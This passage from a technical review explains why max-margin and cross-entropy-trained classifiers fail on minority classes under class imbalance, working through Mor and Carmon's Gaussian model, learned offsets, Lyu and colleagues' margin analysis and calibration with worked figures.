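which divides the score gap by ω where the exponential loss only subtracts log ω. A proportional change of this kind matters as much at a gap of 1,000 as at a gap of 2. The loss also fails the condition of Rosset and colleagues. Reducing the gap by 10 percent raises 1/m by only 11 percent, however large m is, so the closest examples never completely dominate the gradient.

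For the 505 examples at right angles, the coefficients in this tail grow at the rate a′ = ω/a². The solution is approximately

a = (3ωt)^(1/3)

With ω = 100, the minority coefficients are about 4.6 times as large as the majority ones, and this ratio no longer shrinks with time. For the 5 minority examples to have the same total coefficient as the 500 majority examples, the ratio must be 100, which requires a weight of 100³, or one million.

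Wang and colleagues also arrive at the cube of the imbalance ratio, in a more realistic setting. They analysed two classes whose examples scatter around centres at right angles to each other, trained with a loss that behaves like 1/m at large gaps, and tested on equal numbers from each class. With a minority weight close to that cube, the error tends to zero over a sequence of increasingly large problems, while the max-margin classifier's error never falls below 12.5 percent on the same problems. The usual weight, equal to the imbalance ratio, was too small in their simulations except when the imbalance was mild.

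They also trained networks on images of cats and dogs at a ratio of 10 to 1, and on celebrity photographs, continuing after training accuracy reached 100 percent. Class weights had little effect with cross-entropy but helped with the polynomial-tailed loss, and raising the weights to a power between 1.5 and 2 helped more. The polynomial-tailed loss was up to 9 percent more accurate than weighted cross-entropy, though on cats and dogs the gain was smaller and varied considerably between runs.

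### Slow convergence and deep networks

Cross-entropy training would reach the max-margin classifier only if it continued forever, and it approaches that limit extremely slowly. In the same experiment on cats and dogs, Wang and colleagues also tuned several other methods, including cross-entropy with constants added to the scores. The constants should have no effect in the limit, yet this method did about as well as the polynomial-tailed loss. The networks may not have trained long enough to reach the limit, or the linear theory may not describe them well. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that reweighting often helps networks that stop training early but not those trained to convergence.

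*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) shows that the weights of a linear classifier point partly in the max-margin direction long before they converge to it, so the margin matters even when training is far from its limit. For examples of length at most 1 and a largest margin of 0.04, which is close to that of the 505 examples, the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about 0.2 between the weights and the max-margin direction, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

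For deep networks the theory is weaker. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. L-layer networks with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) have this property if they have no offsets. The natural margin for these networks is the smallest score gap divided by the L-th power of the length of the parameter vector. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases.

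Lyu and Li also prove that any direction the parameters converge to satisfies the KKT (first-order) conditions of the margin problem. For a linear classifier, these conditions guarantee the largest margin, as the calculation with v̂ shows. For a deep network, several directions with different margins can satisfy them, so the theorem does not rule out that class weights influence which of these directions the network reaches.

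The margin also grows slowly in practice. When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, the margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still increasing. When they instead increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 in the same number of passes, and the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

Xu and colleagues show that class weights don't affect the largest achievable margin of such a network when a penalty on its parameters shrinks to zero. Their result concerns the best possible solution of the penalized problem, which gradient descent may not find. Zhai and colleagues treat very wide networks as approximately linear in their parameters. This works for squared loss, where the parameters converge to finite values. Under cross-entropy without a penalty, the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation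 no longer holds, so Zhai and colleagues could not extend their theorem to that case.

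## How noise from majority examples outweighs the minority signal

The previous section's 505 examples, all at right angles to each other, have a simple max-margin classifier that gives every example the same coefficient. But examples of the same class have nothing in common, so no classifier trained on them could recognise a new example. Mor and Carmon's model of Gaussian classes keeps the examples almost at right angles but adds a weak signal shared by all examples of a class. In the limit of many features, the model's error on new examples has a short formula, which shows that most of the minority error comes from noise in the majority examples. All offsets stay at zero here because a learned offset causes a separate failure.

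### Weak signals in many dimensions

In this model, an example of class y is the sum of two vectors:

x = μ_y + n

The class centre μ_y is the signal, and n is the noise, which differs between examples. The centres are at right angles to each other, and each has squared length s/√d. The noise n has d independent entries, each with variance 1/d, so its squared length is close to 1. Class y has N_y training examples.

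With s = 1 and 100,000 features, the squared length of a centre is 0.0032, or about 0.3 percent of the squared length of an example. The true centres would still separate the classes almost perfectly, because the noise is spread over 100,000 directions and very little of it lies along the line between two centres. The hard part is finding the centres from a few noisy examples.

The signal shrinks as d grows so that this difficulty stays the same. Suppose a classifier adds up the N training examples of a class and takes the inner product of this sum with a new example of the same class. Each training example contributes s/√d on average, so the signal in the score is Ns/√d. The N noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so their squared lengths add up and their sum has length √N. Its inner product with the new example's noise has a standard deviation of √N/√d. The ratio of signal to noise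 is therefore

(Ns/√d) / (√N/√d) = s√N

which doesn't depend on d. If the squared length of the centres shrank faster than 1/√d, this ratio would go to zero and the classifier would end up guessing. If it shrank more slowly, the ratio would grow without limit and the errors would disappear, however few examples there were.

The same scaling can be expressed as the ratio of a centre's length to the standard deviation of the noise in one direction, which grows as d^(1/4) in Mor and Carmon's model. According to Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, earlier work on two Gaussian classes had shown that good accuracy is possible whenever this ratio grows faster than d^(1/4), whereas classical margin bounds require it to grow faster than √d. Mor and Carmon's model is therefore at the edge of what a linear classifier can learn, where the number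 of examples in each class determines the outcome.

### Why every example becomes a support vector

The max-margin weight vectors are weighted sums of the training examples, with coefficients that depend only on the inner products between examples. With s = 1 and 100,000 features, the average inner product is 1.003 for an example with itself, 0.003 for two examples of the same class, and 0 for two examples of different classes. The inner product of two different examples typically differs from its average by about 0.003, so a single inner product is poor evidence that two examples share a class.

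Mor and Carmon start from the kernel, the table of inner products between all pairs of training examples, and replace every entry with its average. They call this the expected-kernel approximation and prove that the error in the table vanishes as d grows with the training set fixed. For 505 examples and 100,000 features, their bound implies that random overlaps between noise vectors change the squared length of a weighted sum of them by at most about 15 percent.

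After this replacement, all examples of a class are interchangeable, so they all have the same coefficient a_k. Let S_k be the class sum, which is the sum of the feature vectors of all N_k training examples in class k. With two classes, the difference between the weight vectors is

v = w_min − w_maj = a_min S_min − a_maj S_maj

and the score gap of a training example in class k is

a_k (1 + N_k s/√d)

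The 1 comes from the example's own noise, and N_k s/√d from the signal in its class sum. Every gap equals 1 if

a_k = 1 / (1 + N_k s/√d)

These coefficients are positive, so v is a positive combination of examples whose gaps all equal 1. The calculation with v̂ in the previous section showed that such a combination has the largest possible margin, so every training example is a support vector.

If d grows while the class sizes stay fixed, N_k s/√d goes to zero and all the coefficients tend to 1. For c classes, Mor and Carmon show that the weight vector of class y then tends to

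w_y = S_y − (S_1 + … + S_c)/c

Each training example scores about 1 − 1/c for its own class and −1/c for every other class, so the classifier fits the labels as if they were target values in a regression. Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis prove more generally that, with enough features, cross-entropy and squared loss lead to linear classifiers that make the same predictions.

Researchers studied the spread of support vectors before anyone applied it to class imbalance. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) cites a result that, for Gaussian data with equal noise in all directions, every example becomes a support vector once d is on the order of n log n. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that d must grow faster than n for this to happen and found a sharp transition.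 For 505 examples, n log n is about 3,100, far below 100,000.

Equal coefficients require many more features than this, because N_k s/√d is small only if d is much larger than N_k², which is 250,000 for a class of 500 examples. With 100,000 features, the formula gives a coefficient of 0.98 for the minority examples but 0.39 for the majority ones. The majority examples need smaller coefficients because the signal they share already supplies much of their score gap.

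### What remains when two classes are compared

With 5 minority and 500 majority examples, the minority weight vector tends to (S_min − S_maj)/2, where S_min and S_maj are the class sums. Their squared lengths tend to 5 and 500, so majority examples account for 99 percent of the weight vector's squared length. Mor and Carmon identify this as the reason cross-entropy fails in their model.

Most of this majority noise can be harmless, though, when there are many classes. Every weight vector contains the same term, −(S_1 + … + S_c)/c, which shifts all the scores of an example by the same amount. The prediction depends only on differences between scores, where the shared term cancels:

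w_y − w_k = S_y − S_k

The classifier therefore makes the same predictions as scoring each class by the inner product of the new example with that class's sum. When two of ten classes are compared, the training examples of the other eight have no effect, and the harmful noise is the noise in the rival class's sum.

The table gives these scores, multiplied by √d to remove the dependence on dimension, for the set of 505 examples with s = 1. Each entry is a mean plus or minus one standard deviation, in the limit of large d.

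| New example | Minority-class score | Majority-class score |
|---|---|---|
| From the minority class | 5 ± 2.2 | 0 ± 22.4 |
| From the majority class | 0 ± 2.2 | 500 ± 22.4 |

For a new minority example, the majority score has a mean of zero because the centres are at right angles. Its standard deviation is more than four times the mean of the minority score, so noise often makes the majority score higher. A new majority example has equally noisy scores, but its signal of 500 is far larger.

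The asymmetry exists because the signals of N examples all point the same way, so their sum grows in proportion to N, while the noise grows only as √N. A larger class sum is therefore more reliable for recognising its own class, but it only adds noise for an example of a different class.

### The error with 5 minority examples

The difference between the two scores of a new example from class y has mean sN_y and variance N_y + N_k, in the units of the table. Let Q(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The probability that class k outscores the true class y is then

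Q( sN_y / √(N_y + N_k) )

With s = 1 and 5 minority examples, the formula gives:

| Majority training examples | Minority error | Majority error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 6% |
| 50 | 25% | less than 10⁻¹¹ |
| 500 | 41% | practically zero |
| 5,000 | 47% | practically zero |

The five minority examples are equally informative in every row, so the rise in minority error comes entirely from the added majority examples. As more are added, the signal becomes negligible compared with the noise, and the error approaches 50 percent.

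The five examples contain enough information for a much better classifier. Dividing each class sum by its class size before the comparison would make the error in the third row about 1.3 percent for both classes. Margin adjustment, one of the corrections covered later, has this effect in the model.

The errors come from the combination of a weak minority sum and a noisy majority sum, not from memorizing the training set alone. With 500 examples in each class, every example is still a support vector, but the formula gives an error rate of Q(15.8), which is practically zero.

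The minority error depends on the number of examples as well as the imbalance ratio. At a ratio of 100, the formula gives an error of 41 percent for 5 minority examples and 500 majority examples, 24 percent for 50 and 5,000, and 1.3 percent for 500 and 50,000. When the majority class is much larger, the error depends on s²N_y²/N_k, so doubling the minority examples offsets quadrupling the majority examples. This is consistent with the earlier caution about comparing CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT at equal ratios.

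If signal strength differs between classes, the formula uses only the true class's strength. A stronger majority signal doesn't increase the minority error, because that signal is orthogonal to the minority centre.

### Several majority classes

The 50 percent limit applies when there is one majority class. With more than one, a new minority example is classified correctly only if its own class scores higher than every majority class.

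Suppose each of the c − 1 majority classes is much larger than the minority class. For a new minority example, each majority score is normally distributed around zero, so it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The scores are nearly independent, because the class sums are nearly at right angles. As the majority classes grow, the minority score becomes negligible next to theirs, and the minority class wins only if all c − 1 majority scores are negative. The probability of this is 2^(−(c−1)), so the minority error tends to

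1 − 2^(−(c−1))

The next table compares this limit with the error for 5 minority examples and 500 examples in each majority class, again with s = 1.

| Number of classes | Error from random guessing | Minority error, 500 per majority class | Limit for very large majority classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 79% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.8% |

With ten classes, random guessing would classify a minority example correctly one time in ten. The trained classifier does worse because it selects the minority class only when all nine noisy majority scores happen to be low.

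Mor and Carmon's formula for the worst-class error considers one rival class at a time. They observe that this error can approach one half, but with more than two classes the full error can be larger, by up to a factor of c.

### Training examples and new examples

The minority training examples come from the same distribution as new ones, and the classifier gets all of them right. The difference is that a training example's score includes its inner product with itself, because the example is one of the terms in its class sum.

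With 100,000 features, each minority training example has a score gap of 1. About 0.984 of this comes from the example's own noise, and 0.016 from the signal of its class. A new minority example has the same signal, but its noise is not in the class sum, so its average gap is 0.016. Random overlaps between its noise and the noise of the 505 training examples give the gap a standard deviation of 0.045, so it is negative about 36 percent of the time.

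A majority training example also has a gap of 1, but only 0.39 of it comes from the example's own noise. The other 0.61 comes from the signal, which new majority examples share. Since 0.61 is almost 14 times the standard deviation of 0.045, the classifier almost never misclassifies new majority examples.

The error of 36 percent is lower than the 41 percent in the limit because of the smaller majority coefficients, which reduce the noise. The figures for higher dimensions approach the limit:

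| Features | Gap, training examples | Average gap, new majority examples | Average gap, new minority examples | Standard deviation, new examples | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.0050 | 0.018 | 39% |
| 100,000,000 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.00050 | 0.0022 | 41% |

As the number of features increases, the average gap on new minority examples shrinks relative to the gap on training examples, but the error rate barely changes. Training scores are therefore almost useless for predicting the minority error. Even in the last row, where nearly all of the gap on majority training examples also comes from their own noise, the classifier easily recognises new majority examples.

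An earlier paper by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, also uses memorization to explain poor accuracy on minority groups. They found that overparameterized linear models tend to "memorize" as few examples as possible. If a misleading attribute, such as a photograph's background, gives the right answer for the majority group, a model that relies on it only has to memorize the exceptions in the minority group. Mor and Carmon's model has no misleading attribute, and the classifier memorizes examples of every class. The classes differ in how much signal is left once an example's own noise no longer helps.

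### Agreement with simulations

Mor and Carmon tested the approximation on data generated from their model. In one experiment, they used four classes, 100,000 features, and up to 200 training examples in the largest class, and varied the imbalance ratio from 1 to 100. They gave smaller classes stronger signals by setting s = 1.2/√N for a class of N examples. Because s√N was then the same for every class, each class sum was equally informative about its own class, which rules out scarcity as an explanation.

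For two such classes, the formula predicts an error of 20 percent when they are the same size and 45 percent for the smaller class at a ratio of 100. With four classes, the measured error on minority classes also rose with the ratio and closely matched the predictions. Each measurement used 500 new examples per class and five random training sets.

Five further set-ups, also with four classes and 100,000 features, included signals that were equal across classes, stronger in larger classes, or stronger in smaller ones. The predictions were again accurate for each class. In other experiments, Mor and Carmon varied the number of features and found that the approximation was already close in moderate dimensions.

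The predicted curves in these comparisons use the coefficients for the actual number of features, as did the calculation that gave 36 percent, so the comparisons do not show that the simpler limit formula is accurate at 100,000 features. The training sets in the five further set-ups also have at most 355 examples, so there are hundreds of features per example.

The simulations also don't test gradient descent, because Mor and Carmon generally computed the max-margin classifier directly with an optimization program. The simulations confirm that the calculation is correct for data that satisfy its assumptions, but they don't show what happens when the data violate them.

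### Centres that are not at right angles

The result is very sensitive to the angle between class centres. Suppose two centres of equal length have a cosine of κ between them. In the limit of many features, the average gap of a new minority example becomes

(s/√d)(N_min − κN_maj)

while the noise stays the same. With 5 minority and 500 majority examples, a cosine of only 0.01 cancels the minority signal completely.

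| Cosine between centres | Angle | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 93° | 9% |
| 0 | 90° | 41% |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | 50% |
| 0.05 | 87° | 81% |

When the majority and minority signals have a positive cosine, each of the 500 majority examples adds some of the minority signal to the majority class sum. If the cosine is negative, the majority examples point away from the minority class, which helps to identify it.

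In the extreme case, the two classes have opposite centres, μ and −μ, as in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020). Reversing the signs of all the features then turns an example of one class into a typical example of the other. For a classifier without an offset, 5 minority and 500 majority examples are therefore as useful as 505 examples of a single class. Both classes have the same error, so the imbalance does no harm.

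In real features, the cosine between two class centres is more likely to be positive. For example, the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so the inner product of two class centres can't be negative either. If all the examples share a common component, the weight on that component acts as a learned offset, even in a classifier with no explicit bias term. The failure is then a mixture of the two mechanisms.

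Mor and Carmon measured how closely real images match their assumptions. They extracted features with CLIP, a pretrained image model, and tabulated the similarity between every pair of images. They then compared this table with the closest one their assumptions allow, which has a single value for pairs in the same class, zero for pairs in different classes, and a separate value for each image with itself. CIFAR-10 was the closest match. The classes in MNIST were nearly at right angles but had unequal signal strengths, and those in FashionMNIST violated both assumptions.

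### Uneven noise and fewer features

The model also assumes that noise has the same variance in every direction, but in photographs a few properties such as brightness can vary much more than the rest. If one direction contains a tenth of the noise variance, the examples are no longer nearly at right angles. The inner product of two noise vectors is then typically about 0.1 in size, compared with 0.003 when the noise is spread evenly over 100,000 features.

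The max-margin classifier then gives examples unequal coefficients, which reduce its reliance on the noisy direction, so it is no longer a plain difference of class sums. The noise also has fewer independent directions than there are features. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* allows for any pattern of noise variances, but it assumes opposite class centres, and in that case imbalance doesn't hurt a classifier without an offset.

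When the numbers of features and examples are comparable, only some of the examples become support vectors. Lyu and colleagues analysed this case for two classes by letting both numbers grow in a fixed ratio. On new examples, the score gaps within a class follow a bell curve. On training examples, they follow the same curve, except that every gap below the margin is raised to the margin. In their simulation with 10,000 examples and 4,000 features, more than half of the minority training examples had their gaps raised in this way.

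The classifier must fit noise to move these gaps up to the margin, and the ratio of features to examples limits how much noise it can fit. This limit applies to the average over the whole training set, so moving the gaps for most of a small class uses up little of it. Lyu and colleagues use this shared limit to explain why the minority class is affected more.

They found the same pattern in linear classifiers trained on fixed features from real data:

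- 953 blood cells, with 2,000 features from gene-expression measurements
- 555 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and deer, with 512 features from a pretrained ResNet-18
- 6,377 film reviews, with 768 features from BERT

All three training sets were linearly separable. The result shows that training scores can mislead even without 100,000 features or artificial data. It is weaker evidence for the effect of noise in majority class sums, because Lyu and colleagues' theory uses opposite centres and a learned offset, and the offset alone makes the two classes' error rates differ.

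### Unlimited training and fixed features

The formula describes the classifier that gradient descent approaches after unlimited training, but the failure is present from the first step. If all weights start at zero, every class has a predicted probability of 1/c for every example. The first step of gradient descent on cross-entropy then adds a multiple of

S_y − (S_1 + … + S_c)/c

to the weight vector of class y. This is the same expression that Mor and Carmon obtain for unlimited training with very many features.

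With 5 minority examples, 500 majority examples and 100,000 features, the minority error is about 44 percent after the first step, so stopping there would not avoid the noise. The error falls to about 36 percent if training continues indefinitely, because the coefficients of the majority examples shrink relative to those of the minority examples.

The length of training may matter more when classes overlap. In Mor and Carmon's model, the distance between class centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise, grows with the number of features, so a perfect classifier exists in the limit. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) considers classes whose separation need not grow. It proves a positive lower bound on the fraction of new examples that any fixed linear classifier without an offset places on the wrong side of its boundary by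 more than a set distance. To fit every training example from such data, a classifier has to rely on the noise in individual examples, however large the classes are.

The most restrictive assumption for neural networks is that the features are fixed. Training the linear model can only change how it combines the noise in the examples, whereas training a network can also change the features, and with them both the signal and the noise. Mor and Carmon therefore draw conclusions only about the classifier, not about how networks learn features.

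## How a learned offset turns minority predictions into majority ones

So far, the offsets in Mor and Carmon's model have stayed at zero, but most classifiers learn them. In the running example, with 5 minority and 500 majority examples, learning the offsets removes almost all of the majority noise from the weights, but it also raises the minority error from 36 percent to almost 100 percent.

### Why a large offset gives a large margin

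Let B be the majority class's offset minus the minority class's. Because the training examples have length close to 1 and are almost at right angles, the score gap of each is its own coefficient plus or minus B:

- minority: a_min − B
- majority: a_maj + B

Every gap equals 1 if a_min = 1 + B and a_maj = 1 − B. The margin problem minimizes the squared length of the weights plus ρ times the squared offsets, where ρ sets how strongly training holds the offsets down. For two classes this is the same as minimizing

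N_min (1 + B)² + N_maj (1 − B)² + ρB²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

B = (N_maj − N_min) / (N + ρ)

where N is the total number of training examples. Mor and Carmon prove that the same formula gives the offset gap between any two classes when there are more than two.

With 5 minority examples, 500 majority examples and ρ = 1, B is 495/506, or about 0.98, so the minority coefficients are about 1.98 and the majority coefficients about 0.02. Adding the offset reduces the quantity being minimized from 505 to about 21. Without it, each of the 500 majority examples needs its own coefficient to reach the margin. A shared offset raises the scores of all 500 at once, and only the 5 minority examples need larger coefficients to counteract it.

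With offsets, majority examples account for about 1 percent of the squared length of the weight vector, compared with 99 percent without them. The weights therefore contain almost none of the noise that caused the earlier failure.

### Training examples and new examples

The next table splits the average score gap into its sources for 100,000 features and a signal strength of s = 1. At this finite number of features, B is 0.95 rather than 0.98.

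| Example | Its own noise | Class signal | Offset | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority, training | 1.92 | 0.03 | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| Minority, new | 0 | 0.03 | −0.95 | −0.92 |
| Majority, training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Majority, new | 0 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

A minority training example overcomes the offset because the weight vector includes that example's noise with a coefficient of almost 2. A new minority example has no such term. Its gap has a standard deviation of 0.014, so the average new minority example is about 66 standard deviations on the wrong side of the boundary. Majority training examples barely depend on their own noise, and the classifier treats new majority examples almost exactly the same way.

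With the same weights and both offsets set to zero, the classifier would get only about 1.4 percent of new minority examples wrong. The weights are therefore good, and the learned offset causes nearly all the minority errors in this case.

As the number of features d grows, the class signal shrinks in proportion to 1/√d while the offset gap stays near 0.98. Mor and Carmon conclude that the worst-class error tends to 1 whenever two classes differ in size and ρ is finite. With two classes and no offsets, the error can only approach one half, because majority noise makes the prediction for a new minority example close to a coin toss. The offset pushes all of these predictions toward the majority class.

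The limit exaggerates what happens under mild imbalance. With 100 minority and 200 majority examples, s = 1 and 100,000 features, the formula gives a minority error of about 7 percent with learned offsets and almost zero without them. The signal is weaker in one of Mor and Carmon's simulations, where s is 1.2/√N for a class of N examples. With that signal and the same class sizes as above, the minority error is almost 100 percent with offsets and about 25 percent without them.

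More classes shrink the offset gap, because N includes every training example. With nine majority classes of 500 examples each and one minority class of 5, the gap falls to 0.11. With 100,000 features, that is still about six times the class signal of a new minority example.

### How strongly training holds the offset down

Taking smaller steps for the offsets than for the weights raises ρ and shrinks the offset gap. For the set of 505 examples with 100,000 features, the formulas give:

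| ρ | Offset gap | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 0.0019 | 38% |
| Offsets fixed at zero | 0 | 36% |

The scale of the features matters in the same way. If every feature is multiplied by 100, weights 100 times smaller produce the same scores, but the offsets don't shrink. This is equivalent to multiplying ρ by 10,000, so it would lower the minority error in the table from 100 percent to 52 percent without changing the information in the data.

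Mor and Carmon checked the transition in simulations with 100,000 features and four classes of 5, 50, 100 and 200 examples. As ρ increased, the error moved smoothly from its value with offsets to its value without them, changing around √d. The exact point also depends on the class sizes, and in the table it comes at a ρ of several thousand.

In a simulation with imbalance ratios from 1 to 100, learned offsets caused catastrophic failure even when the imbalance was very small. A second experiment used CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images, with 500 examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. The classifier was a kernel method, which replaces inner products with a similarity measure that falls with distance. Its worst-class error was high under cross-entropy's limiting solution, particularly with a learned offset. This supports the claim that learned offsets also increase error on real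 features, but does not show that the error would reach 100 percent.

### Score distributions when examples and features are comparable

Lyu and colleagues derive a harmful offset from the previous section's assumptions that the two classes have opposite centres and that the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. The classes stay a fixed number of noise standard deviations apart, so even the best possible classifier makes some errors. Their margin problem also puts no penalty (ρ = 0) on the offset.

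Let R be half the distance between the centres, and let θ be the angle between the learned weight vector and the line joining the centres. If the weight vector has length 1, the score gaps of new examples follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean

- R cos θ − b for the minority class
- R cos θ + b for the majority class

where b is the amount by which the learned offset moves the boundary toward the minority class. The cut-off in the training scores, described in the previous section, then takes the form

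training gap = max(margin, gap from the distribution for new examples)

On new data, the gaps in each class follow a bell curve, and all the mistakes are in its low part. Training moves that part into a spike at the margin, so training accuracy is perfect.

When the data aren't separable, the same theory predicts that logistic regression raises low training gaps smoothly instead of cutting them off. The effect is small when there are many examples per feature, and it approaches the sharp cut-off as the data get closer to separable.

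### The shared budget

Call the distance by which a training gap rises to reach the margin its raise. An example already above the margin has a raise of zero. Lyu and colleagues prove that the average squared raise over the whole training set can be at most

(d/n) sin²θ

This budget grows with the number of features per example. It also grows when the weights tilt away from the true direction, though this loses some signal. Training pushes the margin toward the largest value the budget allows.

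The offset decides how the two classes share the budget. Suppose the boundary moves a small distance ε toward the minority class. Every majority example below the margin then needs ε less of a raise, and every minority example below it needs ε more. The sum of squared raises changes by about

2ε × (total minority raise − total majority raise)

As long as the total raise is larger for the majority class than for the minority class, moving the boundary frees budget that can be used to increase the margin. The boundary stops moving when the two totals are equal. If 15 percent of the examples are in the minority class, the average raise is then 85/15, or about 5.7, times as large for a minority example as for a majority one.

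For the simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and a minority share of 15 percent, solving Lyu and colleagues' equations gives a margin of 0.94, a weight vector 44 degrees from the true direction, and the following figures:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, new examples | 0.67 | 1.86 |
| Training examples raised to the margin | 61% | 18% |
| Average raise | 0.55 | 0.10 |
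| Error on new examples | 25% | 3% |

With the same weights and the boundary halfway between the centres, the error would be about 10 percent for both classes. If the weights also pointed in the true direction, it would be 4 percent. Of the 21 percentage points of avoidable minority error, the offset causes about 15 and the tilt of the weights about 6. The offset also lowers the majority class's error from 10 percent to 3 percent.

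In simulations with 100 examples and 200 features, Lyu and colleagues found that as the minority share shrank, the minority error rose toward 100 percent and the majority error fell toward zero. They also proved that, without correction, the minority error falls when the minority share, the distance between the centres or the number of examples per feature increases.

### Gene-expression, image and text data

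The three real datasets from the previous section, which showed the same cut-off, have minority shares from 20 percent down to 2 percent:

| Dataset | Minority class | Minority share | Approximate minority training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression in blood cells | memory T cells | 20% | 190 |
| CIFAR-10 images | deer | 10% | 55 |
| Film reviews | negative reviews | 2% | 130 |

In each case, test accuracy was worse for the minority class. Lyu and colleagues later added a test on the internal activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model. They trained a linear classifier to separate truthful answers from false ones, with truthful answers as the minority, and compared the training and test scores in the same way.

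These tests support the description of the scores better than the explanation for them. Real features don't have equal noise in every direction, and something other than the budget could cause a cut-off in the scores. The proofs cover only two classes. With three classes, simulated data and CIFAR-10 features showed a similar cut-off, and Lyu and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to more classes.

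### Unequal margins change only the offset

A common correction is to require the margin on minority training examples to be at least τ times the margin required on majority examples. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with two separable classes and a free offset, changing τ moves the boundary but does not change the direction of the weight vector.

The reason is geometric. Fix a direction for the weight vector and project every training example onto it. Between the lowest minority example and the highest majority example lies an empty interval of some width. The boundary divides this interval into a part of length τ times the majority margin and a part equal to the majority margin, so

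width = (τ + 1) × majority margin

The direction with the widest interval has the largest margin for any value of τ. The factor τ only determines where the boundary lies within that interval. This argument holds for any data distribution.

In the simulation with a 15 percent minority, a τ of about 4.4 would place the boundary halfway between the centres and make both error rates about 10 percent. It could not lower them to 4 percent, because the weights would contain the same noise.

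The result depends on training being able to adjust the offsets. If training holds them at zero, unequal margins have to change the weights instead. Mor and Carmon show that they do this by changing how much each class sum contributes. Penalizing the offsets has a similar but weaker effect.

*When Resampling/reweighting Improves Feature Learning in Imbalanced Classification?* also separates the learned direction from the position of the boundary. It analyses a toy two-class model with comparable numbers of examples and features, and describes a case in which neither resampling nor reweighting improves feature learning, whatever the loss or classifier. The analysis uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous.

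### Three regimes of signal strength

Lyu and colleagues also consider extreme imbalance, in which the minority share shrinks toward zero as the number of features grows. In this setting, the total number of examples grows faster than the number of features, the number of minority examples still grows without limit, and the class centres move further apart. The noise no longer has to be Gaussian, but its entries must be independent and large values must be sufficiently rare.

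The outcome depends on how the number of features per minority example, d/N_min, compares with powers of R:

| Features per minority example | Equal margins | Suitably unequal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than R² | Both errors tend to 0 | Both errors tend to 0 |
| Far more than R², far fewer than R⁴ | Minority error tends to 100%, majority error to 0 | Both errors tend to 0 |
| Far more than R⁴ | Balanced error at least 50% in the limit | Balanced error at least 50% in the limit |

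With a strong signal, the learned offset does no lasting harm, however rare the minority class becomes. With a moderate signal, the weights could separate the two classes almost perfectly with a better offset, but the learned one puts nearly every new minority example on the wrong side of the boundary. With a weak signal, the weights are little better than random, so moving the boundary can't help.

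Simulations with 2,000 features and about 4,300 training examples showed all three patterns. The theoretical boundaries between them are at roughly 200 and 20 minority examples, but the theorem gives only orders of magnitude, and the changes in the simulations were gradual.

In the running example, with 100,000 features and s = 1, R² is about 160 and R⁴ is about 25,000, while there are 20,000 features per minority example. This places the example in the moderate regime, close to the upper edge, which is consistent with its good weights and an offset that ruins minority predictions. The match is only suggestive, because the theorem assumes opposite centres and many more examples than the 505 in this set.

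### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. For instance, when it gives examples a 30 percent chance of being in the minority class, 30 percent of them should be in that class. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency.

Lyu and colleagues measured it in simulations with 1,000 training examples, 500 features and R = 1, after moving the boundary to the position that minimizes balanced error.

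| Minority share | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.18 |

Calibration gets worse as the imbalance grows, mainly because the classifier's probabilities don't reflect how rare the minority class is, and less because of overfitting. At the corrected boundary, the two classes' bell curves have the same height. If 5 percent of the population is in the minority class, then 5 percent of the examples at that boundary are too, yet the classifier gives them a 50 percent probability of being in it. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, this mismatch accounts for nearly all of the error at a 5 percent share. Adding the log odds of the minority class, log(0.05/0.95), to the score before computing the probability would remove most of the error without changing which class the corrected boundary selects.

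The figures also assume a weight vector of length 1. Gradient descent on separable data keeps lengthening the weight vector, so a classifier trained for a long time can be much more overconfident than the table shows, even on balanced data.

### When the fault lies in the weights and when in the offset

The two theories share a balance condition. When the offset is free, the margin problem requires the coefficients of the minority examples to have the same total as those of the majority examples. In the running example the totals are 9.9 and 10.9, and they differ only because ρ is 1 rather than 0. An example's coefficient determines how much its own noise adds to its training gap. In Lyu and colleagues' model this addition is the raise, and the two classes' raises have equal totals. Because the minority class has fewer examples, a learned offset makes the classifier rely on memorized noise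 far more for each minority example than for each majority one, and this noise doesn't help it classify new minority examples.

The models differ in what happens without an offset, which depends on the angle between the class centres:

| Class centres | Offsets | Source of the extra minority error |
|---|---|---|
| At right angles | Fixed at zero | Majority noise in the weights |
| At right angles | Learned | Offset |
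| Opposite | Fixed at zero | None, both classes have equal error |
| Opposite | Learned | Offset |

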